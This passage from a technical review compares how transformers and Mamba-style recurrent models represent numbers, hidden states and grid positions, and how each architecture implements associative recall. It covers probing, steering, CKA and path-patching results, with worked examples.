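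Some pairs of models may not fit a shared space. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected five transformers through a shared space and trained one SAE in it. They first screened candidate models by fitting a linear map from each to Llama-3.2-3B and testing whether the map could pick out the matching text among 4,096. The maps succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% for the others. The same screen would take little compute as a first test for Mamba or RWKV.

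### Whether matched features have the same effects

Features that are active on the same text may still affect the models' predictions differently. Researchers can test this by steering a model, which means increasing a feature's activation and observing how the output changes.

When Ognev and colleagues steered one shared feature in their four transformers, all four models moved towards the same concept. However, scores for how well a feature steers the output agreed only moderately across pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.48, while scores for how clearly a description fits the text that activates a feature had correlations above 0.9. The features therefore match much more closely in when they are active than in how they affect the output.

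Features that detect single tokens had no steering effect in any of the models. If the same is true of Pythia and Mamba, the features that match best between them may reveal the least about how the models reach their predictions.

Ognev and colleagues did not report these steering scores for the hybrid, and Wang and colleagues did not steer their matched pairs. A direct test would be to amplify both features in a matched Pythia–Mamba pair by the same relative amount and compare the changes in next-token probabilities. Pairs from two Pythia seeds would provide the baseline.

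Other studies show that steering works in state-space models, but they do not match the models' features to a transformer's. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by a constant and improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In Mamba-130m, however, they selected 668 of 768 candidates, which is closer to amplifying a whole layer than to steering a feature.

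Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, looked for features in the recurrent state. In Gated DeltaNet, each token writes a matrix vkᵀ into the state, so Young trained an SAE whose features are matrices of the same form. Young then replaced one of the model's own writes with the most active feature and compared the result with deleting the write. In a small Qwen3.5 hybrid, replacement disturbed the predictions less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, and in Mamba-2-370M at 88.1%. The median disturbance from replacement in the small Qwen model was still 37 to 73% of that from deletion, depending on the layer. In a larger Qwen3.5 model, replacement did no better than chance.

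Young also steered the small hybrid by writing a chosen direction into its state at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength. Target tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third of continuations.

These state features are not yet stable enough to match across architectures. When Young retrained the SAE on the same model with a different seed, fewer than 1% of the features reappeared in nearly the same direction. Failing to find them in a transformer would therefore be weak evidence that the two families learn different features.

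## Tests in which the expected representation is known

For a few narrow subjects, such as whole numbers or positions on a grid, researchers can work out what a useful representation has to contain. They can then check whether each model has such a representation, and whether superficially similar models have it in an equally usable form. For ordinary text, nobody can list in advance the features a model should have, so a study that matches features between Pythia and Mamba can only measure how much the two models agree.

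Only two of these studies, one on numbers and one on tracking a changing state, train modern recurrent models such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. The others compare transformers with older recurrent networks (vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs). The state updates in these older networks are nonlinear, unlike Mamba's, so the results may not hold for Mamba.

### Periodic patterns in numbers

The remainder when a number n is divided by T, written n mod T, is the last digit of n when T is 10 and shows whether n is odd or even when T is 2. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *Convergent Evolution* whether language models represent these remainders in their token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. They trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet, a Mamba-2 and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. All four used the Llama-3 tokenizer, which has a single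 token for each number from 0 to 999. The first three models had 316 to 320 million parameters, and the LSTM had 232 million.

One measurement looked for patterns that repeat along the number line. With e(n) as the embedding of n, and N = 1,000 numbers, the Fourier transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

A peak in ‖F(ν)‖² at ν = 1/10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers. All four models had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, as did every pretrained model that Fu and colleagues examined. Word vectors from before the transformer had them too. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

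The other measurement was a linear probe that predicted n mod T from e(n). Cohen's kappa corrects its accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. At T = 10, a kappa of 85% corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%. The table gives kappa at T = 10 for the optimizers Muon and AdamW.

| Model | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
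| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | – | Near chance |

The LSTM therefore has the periodic pattern without the readable remainders. Its peak at period 10 was in fact larger than the transformer's.

### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Group the numbers by remainder, so that 3, 13, 23 and so on form one class, and let Φ be the total power at all frequencies that are multiples of 1/T, except zero. Averaging the embeddings within each class keeps only the part that repeats every T numbers, so Φ/N equals the variance between the class averages. The theorem has two parts:

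- If Φ is zero, no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance.
- Φ can be as large as one likes while the best linear probe stays as close to chance as one likes.

So power at the right period is necessary but not sufficient. The second part follows from a construction simple enough to work by hand. Take the numbers from 0 to 99, write each as n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m the tens digit, and give it a one-dimensional embedding:

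e(n) = r + Bm

| | B = 0.01 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 3, 13 and 93 | 3, 3.01, 3.09 | 3, 13, 93 |
| Variance between class averages | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Variance within each class | 0.000825 | 825 |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | At most 19% |

The average for last digit r is r + 4.5B. Changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount, so the variance between them doesn't change, and neither does the power at period 10. When B is 0.01, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.09, well away from those ending in 4. When B is 10, numbers with different last digits interleave. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each, but every run of ten consecutive numbers contains each last digit exactly once. So the probe gets about one number in ten right, plus at most nine more from incomplete runs at the ends of intervals.

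When B is 10, the embedding is n, and a nonlinear classifier could still recover the last digit. A failed linear probe shows only that the next layer could not read the last digit with a single matrix, not that the model lacks it.

The first part of the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose that 0, 2 and 4 have embeddings of −1, −1 and 2, and that 1, 3 and 5 have embeddings of 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but guessing "even" for negative embeddings and "odd" for positive ones is right for four of the six numbers. The claim holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe the study uses, because its training loss is lowest at zero weights when the class averages are equal.

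In a real embedding with 1,024 dimensions, it matters whether any direction has much more variance between classes than within them. In the example, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is 10,000 when B is 0.01 and 0.01 when B is 10. Fu and colleagues computed the largest such ratio over all directions and found it about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

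### Architecture, optimizer and data

The LSTM's lack of a residual stream is a more likely cause of its failure than recurrence, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, kappa rose from chance to 85% at T = 2 and 39% at T = 10. Residual connections add no parameters, so this result is better evidence that the LSTM didn't fail for lack of capacity than their other test, in which a smaller four-layer LSTM also failed.

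The repaired LSTM still scored well below the transformer's 72.1% with AdamW. It had no MLPs and about half as many parameters outside the embeddings, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to its recurrence.

Among the other three models, the choice of optimizer mattered at least as much as the architecture. Switching the transformer from Muon to AdamW lowered its score by 13.3 percentage points, while the largest gap between architectures was 8.7 points under Muon and 10.4 under AdamW. The paper states that the transformer performed best under both optimizers, but the ranking also changed, since at T = 10 Mamba-2 beat the transformer by 8 points under AdamW. A comparison using only one optimizer could therefore have reached a different conclusion about which architecture represents numbers better, depending on the optimizer chosen.

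Fu and colleagues also retrained the transformer with Muon while hiding different kinds of information in the text. The periodic peaks appeared in every case, but the probe scores fell in at least some cases.

| What the model could learn from | Kappa at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0% |
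| Windows of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers from other documents in place of the real ones | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random by overall frequency | Chance |

Whether remainders can be read from a model's representations thus depends on which words and numbers occur near each other. Windows of 64 tokens already gave most of the benefit, and these are probably too short to strain a fixed-size state. That may be why the two modern recurrent models did nearly as well as the transformer.

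Another reason is that comparing embeddings is a lenient test of whether architectures differ. A token's embedding is the same in every text, and the token mixer affects it only through training. Agreement between embeddings therefore does not show what the models carry forward as they process text.

For the easy remainders (T = 2, 5 and 10), kappa was above 98% in all eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, including Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B. Results varied more for the harder T = 3, where kappa was 99.4% in Mamba-2.8B but 48.5% in Falcon-Mamba-7B, and 99.8% in Llama-3-8B but 73.7% in Llama-3.2-3B. The differences within each family are about as large as any between the families, and these models also differ in training data and tokenizer.

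Another test used numbers of up to six digits, which the tokenizers split into two or three tokens, and probed the middle layer at the last token. The last token always contains the last digit, so n mod 10 doesn't require combining tokens, although Fu and colleagues consider this test harder because the model has to combine them through attention or recurrence. The remainder after division by 1,000 is more informative about combining tokens, because the last token may hold fewer than three digits. Mamba-2.8B scored 98.7% on that task and GPT-2 XL scored 99.0%. The remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit, and all seven models tested were at chance.

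Even two transformers can learn different representations when the task does not require a particular one. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into groups of three, each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, and probes at T = 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimizers. When the numbers were below 1,000, each was a single token, and the task did not require remainders. The representation then varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. On such a task, a difference between a transformer and a Mamba would mean little without a baseline for how much models differ between seeds.

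### Several hidden processes at once

In another test, theory predicts how many dimensions a representation needs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five processes running side by side. Each process has a hidden state that changes over time, and emits a symbol at each step. The five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens, so the tokens themselves do not show that there are five processes.

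To predict the next token, a model has to keep track of what the past implies about the hidden states. If a process has three possible states, two probabilities are enough, because the third follows from them. The five processes can be tracked in two ways:

- Jointly, with a probability for every combination of states: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.
- Separately, with two numbers for each process: 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

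Two of the five processes cannot be described in terms of ordinary hidden states, but like the other three, they need two numbers each. When the processes are independent, the number of dimensions can distinguish a joint representation from one that keeps the processes separate. Accuracy cannot, because both representations allow perfect prediction. A linear probe for each process cannot either, because adding up entries in the joint representation gives that process's probabilities.

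Shai and colleagues counted how many principal components hold 95% of the variance in the activations. A representation that keeps the five processes separate should need 10, and a joint one about 135. Their transformers needed about 11, and the subspaces for the five processes were nearly at right angles. The main model was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the full joint representation, but models 480 dimensions wide also kept the processes separate.

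Recurrent networks also tended to learn the separate representation rather than the joint one, but less strongly. A vanilla RNN of width 32 needed about 10 components, and one of width 64 needed about 16. An LSTM of width 32 behaved roughly like an RNN twice its size. Most of these networks were too small to hold the joint representation, so the best evidence comes from an RNN of width 256, which had room for it but stayed much closer to the separate one. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the weaker tendency comes from the architecture or from how training proceeds.

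Dimensionality depends a good deal on the stage of training. When Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, the processes were no longer independent given the text, so tracking them separately lost information. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps, and expanded only later, if the noise was strong enough. Two models at different stages of this training would differ in dimensionality even with the same architecture.

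### Positions on a grid

Transformers and recurrent networks differed more clearly in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). The models read the moves of a random walker that starts at the centre of a grid and must reach a given point after exactly 20 moves. In one variant it returns to the start, in another it ends at one of two points, and in a third it must avoid obstacles. In all three, the walker's position (x, y) and the number of moves so far, t, are all one needs to predict the rest of the walk.

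To compute these coordinates, the transformers' first attention layer gave nearly equal weight to every earlier move and represented left and right, and up and down, as opposite directions. After right, right, up and left, the average move is (1/4, 1/4), which is the position (1, 1) divided by the four moves. After t moves, the layer produces x/t and y/t, along with a time signal close to log t.

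A linear map from these three numbers explained 86 to 99% of the variance in the residual stream just after attention. This representation was also nearly the same across the three variants. The MLP then turned the numbers into predictions that suited each variant.

The 60 recurrent networks, all LSTMs and GRUs, predicted the moves about equally well, apart from the smallest ones in the variant with obstacles. Linear probes recovered the three coordinates from their states almost perfectly at moderate widths, but the coordinates explained only 48 to 79% of the variance in the states. Linear CKA was uniformly high between recurrent networks. Between a recurrent network and a transformer, it was about 0.5 to 0.7 in the two simpler variants and lower with obstacles. The study concludes that all the networks have to track the position, but only the transformers isolate it in a separate stage.

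The comparison favours the transformers in two ways. First, it tests for the coordinates x/t and y/t, which an average produces. A network that kept running totals of x, y and t would hold the same information but score lower, because x is not a linear function of x/t and log t. Second, the transformers' score comes from a point halfway through a layer, before the MLP. After the MLP, the coordinates were harder to recover even in the transformers. An LSTM has no equivalent halfway point, because its state has to serve as both memory and output.

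The tests included no modern state-space model. Mamba could plausibly use running totals, since a linear recurrence that doesn't decay produces them, or separate stages, since a residual stream leaves room for them.

### Tracking a state, layer by layer

The study with the widest range of architectures is by Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, who trained small transformers, Mambas, Mamba-2s, LSTMs and GRUs on three tasks with a known answer at every position:

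- Parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- S₃: the current order of three objects, after a series of swaps and rotations.
- Bracket depth: how many brackets are currently open.

All the models had four layers, with a probe at each layer to decode the correct answer. The scores are corrected for chance in the same way as kappa and averaged over four seeds.

| Model | Parity, layer 3 | S₃, layer 3 | Bracket depth, layer 1 |
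|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Mamba | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GRU | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

By the last layer, every model scored above 0.9 on every task. Jiang interprets the earlier layers as showing a reversal between tasks. On parity and S₃, the answer emerges gradually across the transformer's layers but only at the end in Mamba and the recurrent networks. On bracket depth, it appears almost immediately in the transformer and a layer or two later in the others.

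The bracket result is fairly clear, but the evidence for the other half of the reversal is shaky. On S₃, Mamba was ahead of the transformer at layer 3, and Mamba-2 was level with it. On parity, individual transformer seeds ranged from 0.27 to 0.95. The GRU doesn't fit the pattern on any task. Jiang treats the reversal as an observation rather than a result, and reports that predictions fixed in advance for three further tasks all failed.

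The difference on brackets also appeared in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M to count open brackets in Python code. Probe accuracy came within one percentage point of its best value 55% of the way through Pythia's layers and 83% of the way through Mamba's. Without fine-tuning, bracket depth was most readable at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B and layer 24 of 49 in Mamba-1.4B. So a particular property can become readable much earlier in one model than in the other, even if layers at equal relative depth generally group tokens similarly.

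The training target can matter more than the architecture. Using the same bracket sequences, Jiang trained some four-layer models to predict the nesting depth and others to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, then probed all of them for the type. At layer 3, the probe scored 0.96 on the transformer trained on type and 0.54 on the one trained on depth, where chance is 0.50. For Mamba, the scores were 0.80 and 0.50, respectively.

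Models with equally readable answers can also behave differently on longer inputs. The LSTM, Mamba and the transformer were all trained on sequences of 40 tokens, and at that length the parity was almost perfectly readable from the last layer of each. At 120 tokens, the LSTM still got every parity right, but Mamba got only 77% right and the transformer 67%.

### Whether the models use what a probe reads

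To test whether a model relies on some piece of information, researchers often remove the direction that a probe uses and see whether the model gets worse. Jiang shows that this removes much less information than it seems to. Suppose a model stores an answer y twice, as the vector (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the answer from the second. In the trained models, new probes recovered nearly all of the original accuracy after a single direction was removed.

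Jiang therefore removed one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until the probes failed or a limit was reached. On parity, the fine-tuned Pythia-160M lost 71% of its accuracy above chance, and Mamba-130M lost 89%. They lost less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions instead. Both models evidently depend on the information the probes could decode. The two models' losses are too uncertain to compare, because they varied widely between seeds and most of the removals at this model size were incomplete.

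Usama and Chang concluded from a similar test that models barely use the information they share. But if that information remained in other directions, the models may still have used it.

### When one model is better at the task

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares two-layer transformers, LSTMs and GRUs on five small tasks, including modular arithmetic, brackets and looking up stored pairs. On the bracket task, a normalized CKA-based similarity index was 0.90 between the LSTM and the GRU, but 0.55 to 0.68 between either of them and the transformer.

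However, the recurrent networks were also much better at the tasks under the study's training settings. The low scores could mean that transformers solve the task differently or that they hadn't solved it. The paper warns about this and about the opposite error, since CKA stayed moderately high even when all the models performed near chance.

A small example shows how both errors arise. Let a describe the current token and b the state that the task requires, where a and b have equal variance and are uncorrelated. A model that has learned the task has the representation [a, b], and one that hasn't has only [a].

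| Pair of models | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Both have learned the task | 1 |
| Only one has learned it | 0.71 |
| Neither has learned it | 1 |

The similarity score falls when the models differ in skill, regardless of their architectures. Two models that have learned nothing get a perfect score because they receive the same tokens.

CKA also compares only the arrangement of states, not how one state leads to the next. *Dynamical similarity analysis uniquely captures how computations develop in RNNs* (2024) reports that a measure based on these transitions was more reliable than CKA on test cases with known computations. When applied to Mamba, the measure suggested that the model, unlike the older RNNs, may be able to learn a task without changing its recurrent dynamics.

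When models differ in how well they have learned a task, one remedy is to compare them at the same accuracy instead of after the same amount of training. Jiang did this with Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B on the bracket-type test. At first, one Pythia run scored near chance and one Mamba run scored 0.81, but the runs also differed in how well they had learned the task, so the gap could not be attributed to architecture alone. When Jiang probed each model at the first checkpoint that reached a fixed accuracy, the scores were 0.84 and 0.86 for Pythia and 0.85 and 0.87 for Mamba.

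## How each architecture recalls a pair from the text

Associative recall is simple enough for researchers to trace how a model reaches its answer. In the text "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", each letter is a key and the number after it is its value. The final C is a query, and the correct continuation is 3. The pairs change from text to text, so a model has to find the answer in the text because it can't memorize the pairs during training.

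### The transformer's induction circuit

An attention head at the final C can easily find the earlier C, at position 3. But the answer is at position 4, where the vector starts out as the embedding of "3" and has nothing in common with the query. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason a transformer needs two attention layers for the task.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 4 attends to position 3 and copies C into the residual stream. The vector at position 4 now represents "3, preceded by C". In a later layer, an induction head at position 9 compares its own token, C, with the token that preceded each earlier position. Only position 4 matches, so the head copies 3 from there. If xₛ stands for the token at position s, the output is

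yₜ = Σₛ wₜₛ xₛ, with wₜₛ = exp(β xₛ₋₁·xₜ) / Σᵣ exp(β xᵣ₋₁·xₜ)

where β controls how sharply the head prefers a match. If a match scores 10 and everything else scores 0, position 4 gets 99.96% of the weight.

The evidence for this circuit is strong in small models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, removing heads from attention-only models shows that induction heads cause much of these models' ability to learn from context. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. The components vary even among transformers, and according to the survey, the mechanism gets more complicated in larger models with MLPs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced one such variant, in which the second attention layer received both its queries and keys through the first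 layer's MLP.

### The same lookup in one Mamba layer

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, show how a single Mamba layer can do the whole job. They simplify Mamba by removing its gate, nonlinearities and decay, which leaves linear attention behind a short convolution. A convolution that spans two tokens gives the recurrence both the current token and the previous one. The layer stores the current token under the previous one, then looks up the current token:

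Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + xₜxₜ₋₁ᵀ
yₜ = Sₜxₜ = Σₛ (xₛ₋₁·xₜ) xₛ

Apart from the softmax, this is the induction head's formula. In the example, the state builds up as follows:

| Position | Token | What the layer adds to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 under A |
| 3 | C | C under 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 under C |
| 5 | F | F under 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 under F |
| 7 | D | D under 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 under D |
| 9 | C | C under 1 |

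At position 9, the layer looks up C and gets 3, the only token stored under C. When Koren and colleagues trained the simplified model, its weights had almost exactly this structure. The query interacted only with the stored previous tokens, and the output drew only on the stored current tokens. The trained model's vectors are too short to keep every token perfectly separate. Each stored pair therefore adds a little noise to the answer, which limits how many pairs the state can hold.

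The simplified model fails completely without the convolution because each token then adds a term to the state that depends on that token alone. "A 2 C 3" and "A 3 C 2" contain the same tokens, so they would leave the same state, and the model could not recover which number belongs to C.

### Path patching in Mamba-130m

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit in Mamba-130m, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it random sequences of the form A B … A, where it should predict B, and used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. They tested five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens, with 128 sequences for each.

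They first replaced the recurrent state just before the second A, one layer at a time, with the state from a text that had a different token in place of B. Of Mamba-130m's 24 layers, numbered from 0, layer 17 had by far the largest effect. Replacing its state lowered the logit of B, its raw score before the softmax, by 8 to 10 at every distance. A drop of 9 divides a token's odds by about 8,000. Layer 20 had an effect of at most 2, and layer 12 had an effect of about 2 at the two longest distances.

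Wang and colleagues then worked backwards within layer 17:

| Activation replaced in layer 17 | Token changed | Drop in the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the recurrence at A or at B | B | 0.01 or less |
| Input to the recurrence one position after B | B | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| Input to the convolution at B | B | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Input to the convolution at A | A | 8.3 to 11.4 |
| Input to the convolution at B | A | −0.7 to 1.5 |

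The convolution therefore collects A and B from their own positions and combines them one position after B. At that position, the recurrence writes the result into its state. In the recall example, the layer would write the pair "C 3" when it reaches F.

The last row shows that the vector at B has little usable information about A when it enters layer 17, whereas a transformer's induction circuit stores that information at B.

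The first test measured only each state's direct effect, excluding any effect that passes through the states of other layers. An earlier layer that only prepared the input for layer 17 would have seemed unimportant, so the full circuit may be larger.

### Writing one position late

Wang and colleagues call this delay "off by one". The delay isn't necessary, since the circuit Koren and colleagues describe stores the pair at the value's own position.

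In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same delay in Mamba-370m on a different task. The text names three friends and then describes two of them giving something to the third, whom the model has to name. Much of the relevant information passed through layer 39 of 48, where the convolution moved each name forward by one position before the recurrence stored it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed the model's answer as intended more than 95% of the time by editing the input to the recurrence one position after a name, subtracting the average vector for that name and adding the average for another. Wang and colleagues also saw the delay on a version of this task.

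Neither team knows why the delay occurs. One possible explanation, that Mamba needs the next token to determine whether a name continues, is unlikely. For names of several tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw the trace one position after the first token, not after the last. The delay also appears in small models trained on symbols that are always a single token.

### Where each model stores the association

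Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained those small models for *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*. The models had two layers, spanned several architectures, and were trained on associative recall, with 32 pairs in each text and a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. To find where each model stored the association, the researchers changed the relevant key, for example by turning "C 3" into "K 3", so that the model could no longer answer the query. They then restored the original vector at one position in the second layer's input and checked whether the correct answer came back.

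- If restoring the vector at the value (3) works, the first layer has already stored the key there, and the second layer uses that record. This is induction.
- If restoring the vector at the query (the final C) works, the first layer has already found the answer. This is direct retrieval in the first layer.
- If restoring the vector at the key (the first C) works, the information has not yet left its original position, and the second layer does the retrieval alone.

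The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, at a width of 256. Based is a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with linear attention. Hyena uses long learned filters to mix tokens, and H3 is a state-space model older than Mamba.

| Model | Original text | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
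| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 | Induction |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 | Induction |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 | Direct retrieval |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 | Direct retrieval |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 | Direct retrieval |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Did not learn the task |

The mechanisms are clearly distinct, and almost all of the lost probability returns at a single position. Results from one-layer models confirm this. Attention and Based failed with one layer, while Mamba was correct 96.25% of the time, slightly more often than with two layers (91.25%).

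The ranking of the recurrent models is less certain. DeltaNet scored 85.3% at a width of 64 but only 55.5% at 128, which suggests that some training runs went badly. The layer that retrieves the value can also vary. At a width of 32, Mamba used its second layer instead of its first.

Attention also needed position embeddings, which encode where each token is. Without them, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5.62%, presumably because a previous-token head could no longer identify the previous token. Convolutions and recurrences process tokens in order, so they don't need position embeddings.

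### What the short convolution contributes

"Direct retrieval" describes Mamba's behaviour, not the mechanism inside the layer. To study that mechanism, Arora and colleagues first varied the width of the short convolution. Mamba learned the task with filters that spanned two, three or four tokens, but its performance was close to zero with a width of one or no convolution. A filter must span at least two tokens to include the previous token. Based also failed when its filters spanned fewer than two.

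They then changed the key again and restored the output of the convolution at different positions. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution moved the information about the key to the next key. In "A 2 C 3 F", for example, information about C moves to F, which is one position after the value, as in Mamba-130m. In the remaining model, the second layer's convolution moved the information to the value.

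Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, since the convolution associates the key with its value and the recurrence retrieves that value. Their earlier test did not detect this because both steps happen inside a single layer, between the points they measured.

They also conclude that Mamba needs the convolution for this task. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, however, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained one-layer models on a version of the task with several queries per text and found that Mamba does not need the convolution.

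| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with a convolution | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without its convolution | 98% |

The two attention results support Arora and colleagues' account. With a convolution on its keys or values, attention no longer needs a separate layer to bring in the previous token. The last row contradicts the claim that Mamba needs its convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, so a less thorough search could easily have missed it. Having several queries in each text may also have made the task easier to learn.

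The full Mamba can associate neighbouring tokens without a convolution. Its decay depends on the current token, so reading "3" can alter the trace of C in a way that depends on the 3. The simplified model of Koren and colleagues has no decay, so it cannot associate tokens this way. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not trace how their model found the answers, but their result suggests that the convolution makes recall easier to learn without being strictly necessary.

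### When the key and value are not adjacent

In ordinary text, related words are often several tokens apart, and the distance varies. To complete "Ana ordered soup and Ben ordered rice. The soup went to", a model must link "soup" to "Ana". Arora and colleagues imitated this with a task called associative treecall. A random grammar generates strings with a tree structure, in which each symbol's parent comes later in the string, at a varying distance. The model must name the parent of a given symbol.

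Attention and Based again used induction, and Mamba again used direct retrieval. Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture at every width, even though a short filter seems poorly suited to varying distances.

Mamba also learned this task without its convolution. At a width of 256, it scored 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. In this version, restoring the vector at the value recovered most of the lost performance. The first layer's recurrence carried the key to the value, as a previous-token head does in a transformer, and the second layer looked it up there.

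A two-layer Mamba without convolutions could in principle do the same on the simpler recall task. If its first layer used a large step size for keys and a small one for values, the layer's state would still hold C when it reached 3, and the layer could write C into the residual stream at that position. The failure in Arora and colleagues' experiment therefore probably comes from training rather than a limit on what the recurrence can compute. The tree task used only 20 symbols and twice as many passes through the training data, which may have made this solution easier to find.

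High scores on the tree task don't always require induction, because some symbols are more likely than others to be the parent of a given symbol. Attention scored 74.69% with one layer and 96.25% with two. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the query–answer pairs out of training, two-layer attention scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on new ones. Mamba relied on memorized pairs more than the other architectures did, but still generalized somewhat. Every architecture except one purely convolutional model used largely the same mechanism for new and familiar pairs.

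### A bias from the convolution

The convolution makes it easy to store "C, then 3", but the blend it produces depends on the order of the tokens. For example, a filter with weights 1 and 2 turns the tokens a and b into a + 2b, but b and a into b + 2a. The recurrence receives only the blend, so it may not detect that the two sequences contain the same tokens.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with a matching task in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*. The model reads five arrangements of the same three numbers, then one of them in reverse, and must identify which one was reversed. Filler tokens keep the reversed sequence out of reach of the convolutions, so the model needs the recurrence to make the comparison. Mamba learned the training examples perfectly but was no better than chance on new ones, while a transformer solved the task. Mamba also solved it when Chen and colleagues added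 position embeddings and a connection that bypassed the convolution to feed input directly to the recurrence.

Chen and colleagues used another task to show that this bias comes from the convolution. Each of four symbols stands for an operation, and the model applies two of them to a number. Training never includes the pair "4 3", and the answer for "3 4" is an exception that does not follow from the two operations. For "4 3", a model can either combine the two operations or copy the exception from "3 4". Mamba had a strong tendency to combine them, whereas a transformer can learn either solution, depending on the size of its initial weights. When the researchers set all the filter weights to 1, so that the order of the symbols no longer affected the convolution's output, Mamba tended to copy the exception instead. When they added a convolution to a transformer, it developed a tendency like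 that of the unmodified Mamba.

Cutting the recurrence's connections from the number and the two symbols to later tokens barely changed Mamba's answers on this task, so the answers depended almost entirely on the convolution. The models were small and the data artificial, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the bias persists in larger models. Still, some apparent differences between attention and recurrence may be effects of the convolution.

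### In what sense the algorithm is the same

Wang and colleagues write that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but Mamba and attention fall into different categories in the test between layers. Both findings can be true because they describe the models at different levels of detail.

| | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| What links the key to its value | A previous-token head | The short convolution |
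| Where the link forms | At the value | Usually one position after the value |
| What holds the link | The residual stream, then the KV cache | The recurrent state |
| What looks it up | An induction head in a later layer | The recurrence in the same layer |
| Attention or Mamba layers needed | Two | One |

Both models link each token to the one before it, then use the current token to look up what followed it earlier. At that level, the algorithm is the same, and the formulas for the simplified circuits differ only by a softmax. But the components, positions and number of layers differ, so a finding about one model's circuit may not hold for the other. For example, erasing C from the residual stream at "3" after the first layer should break recall in a two-layer transformer but have little effect in most of the small Mamba models.

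Where a model stores the association depends largely on whether it links the pair and retrieves the value in the same layer, so these differences do not exactly match the division between attention and recurrence. Based retrieves values with linear attention, which is a recurrence, but it stores the association at the value, as a transformer does, because its convolution is in a separate layer. Attention with a built-in convolution can recall a pair in one layer, like Mamba.

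In a transformer that uses induction, the residual stream vector at "3" has to include information about C, but in Mamba the link between C and "3" can form and remain inside a layer. The two models' vectors at "3" could therefore be quite different even though the models follow the same two steps.

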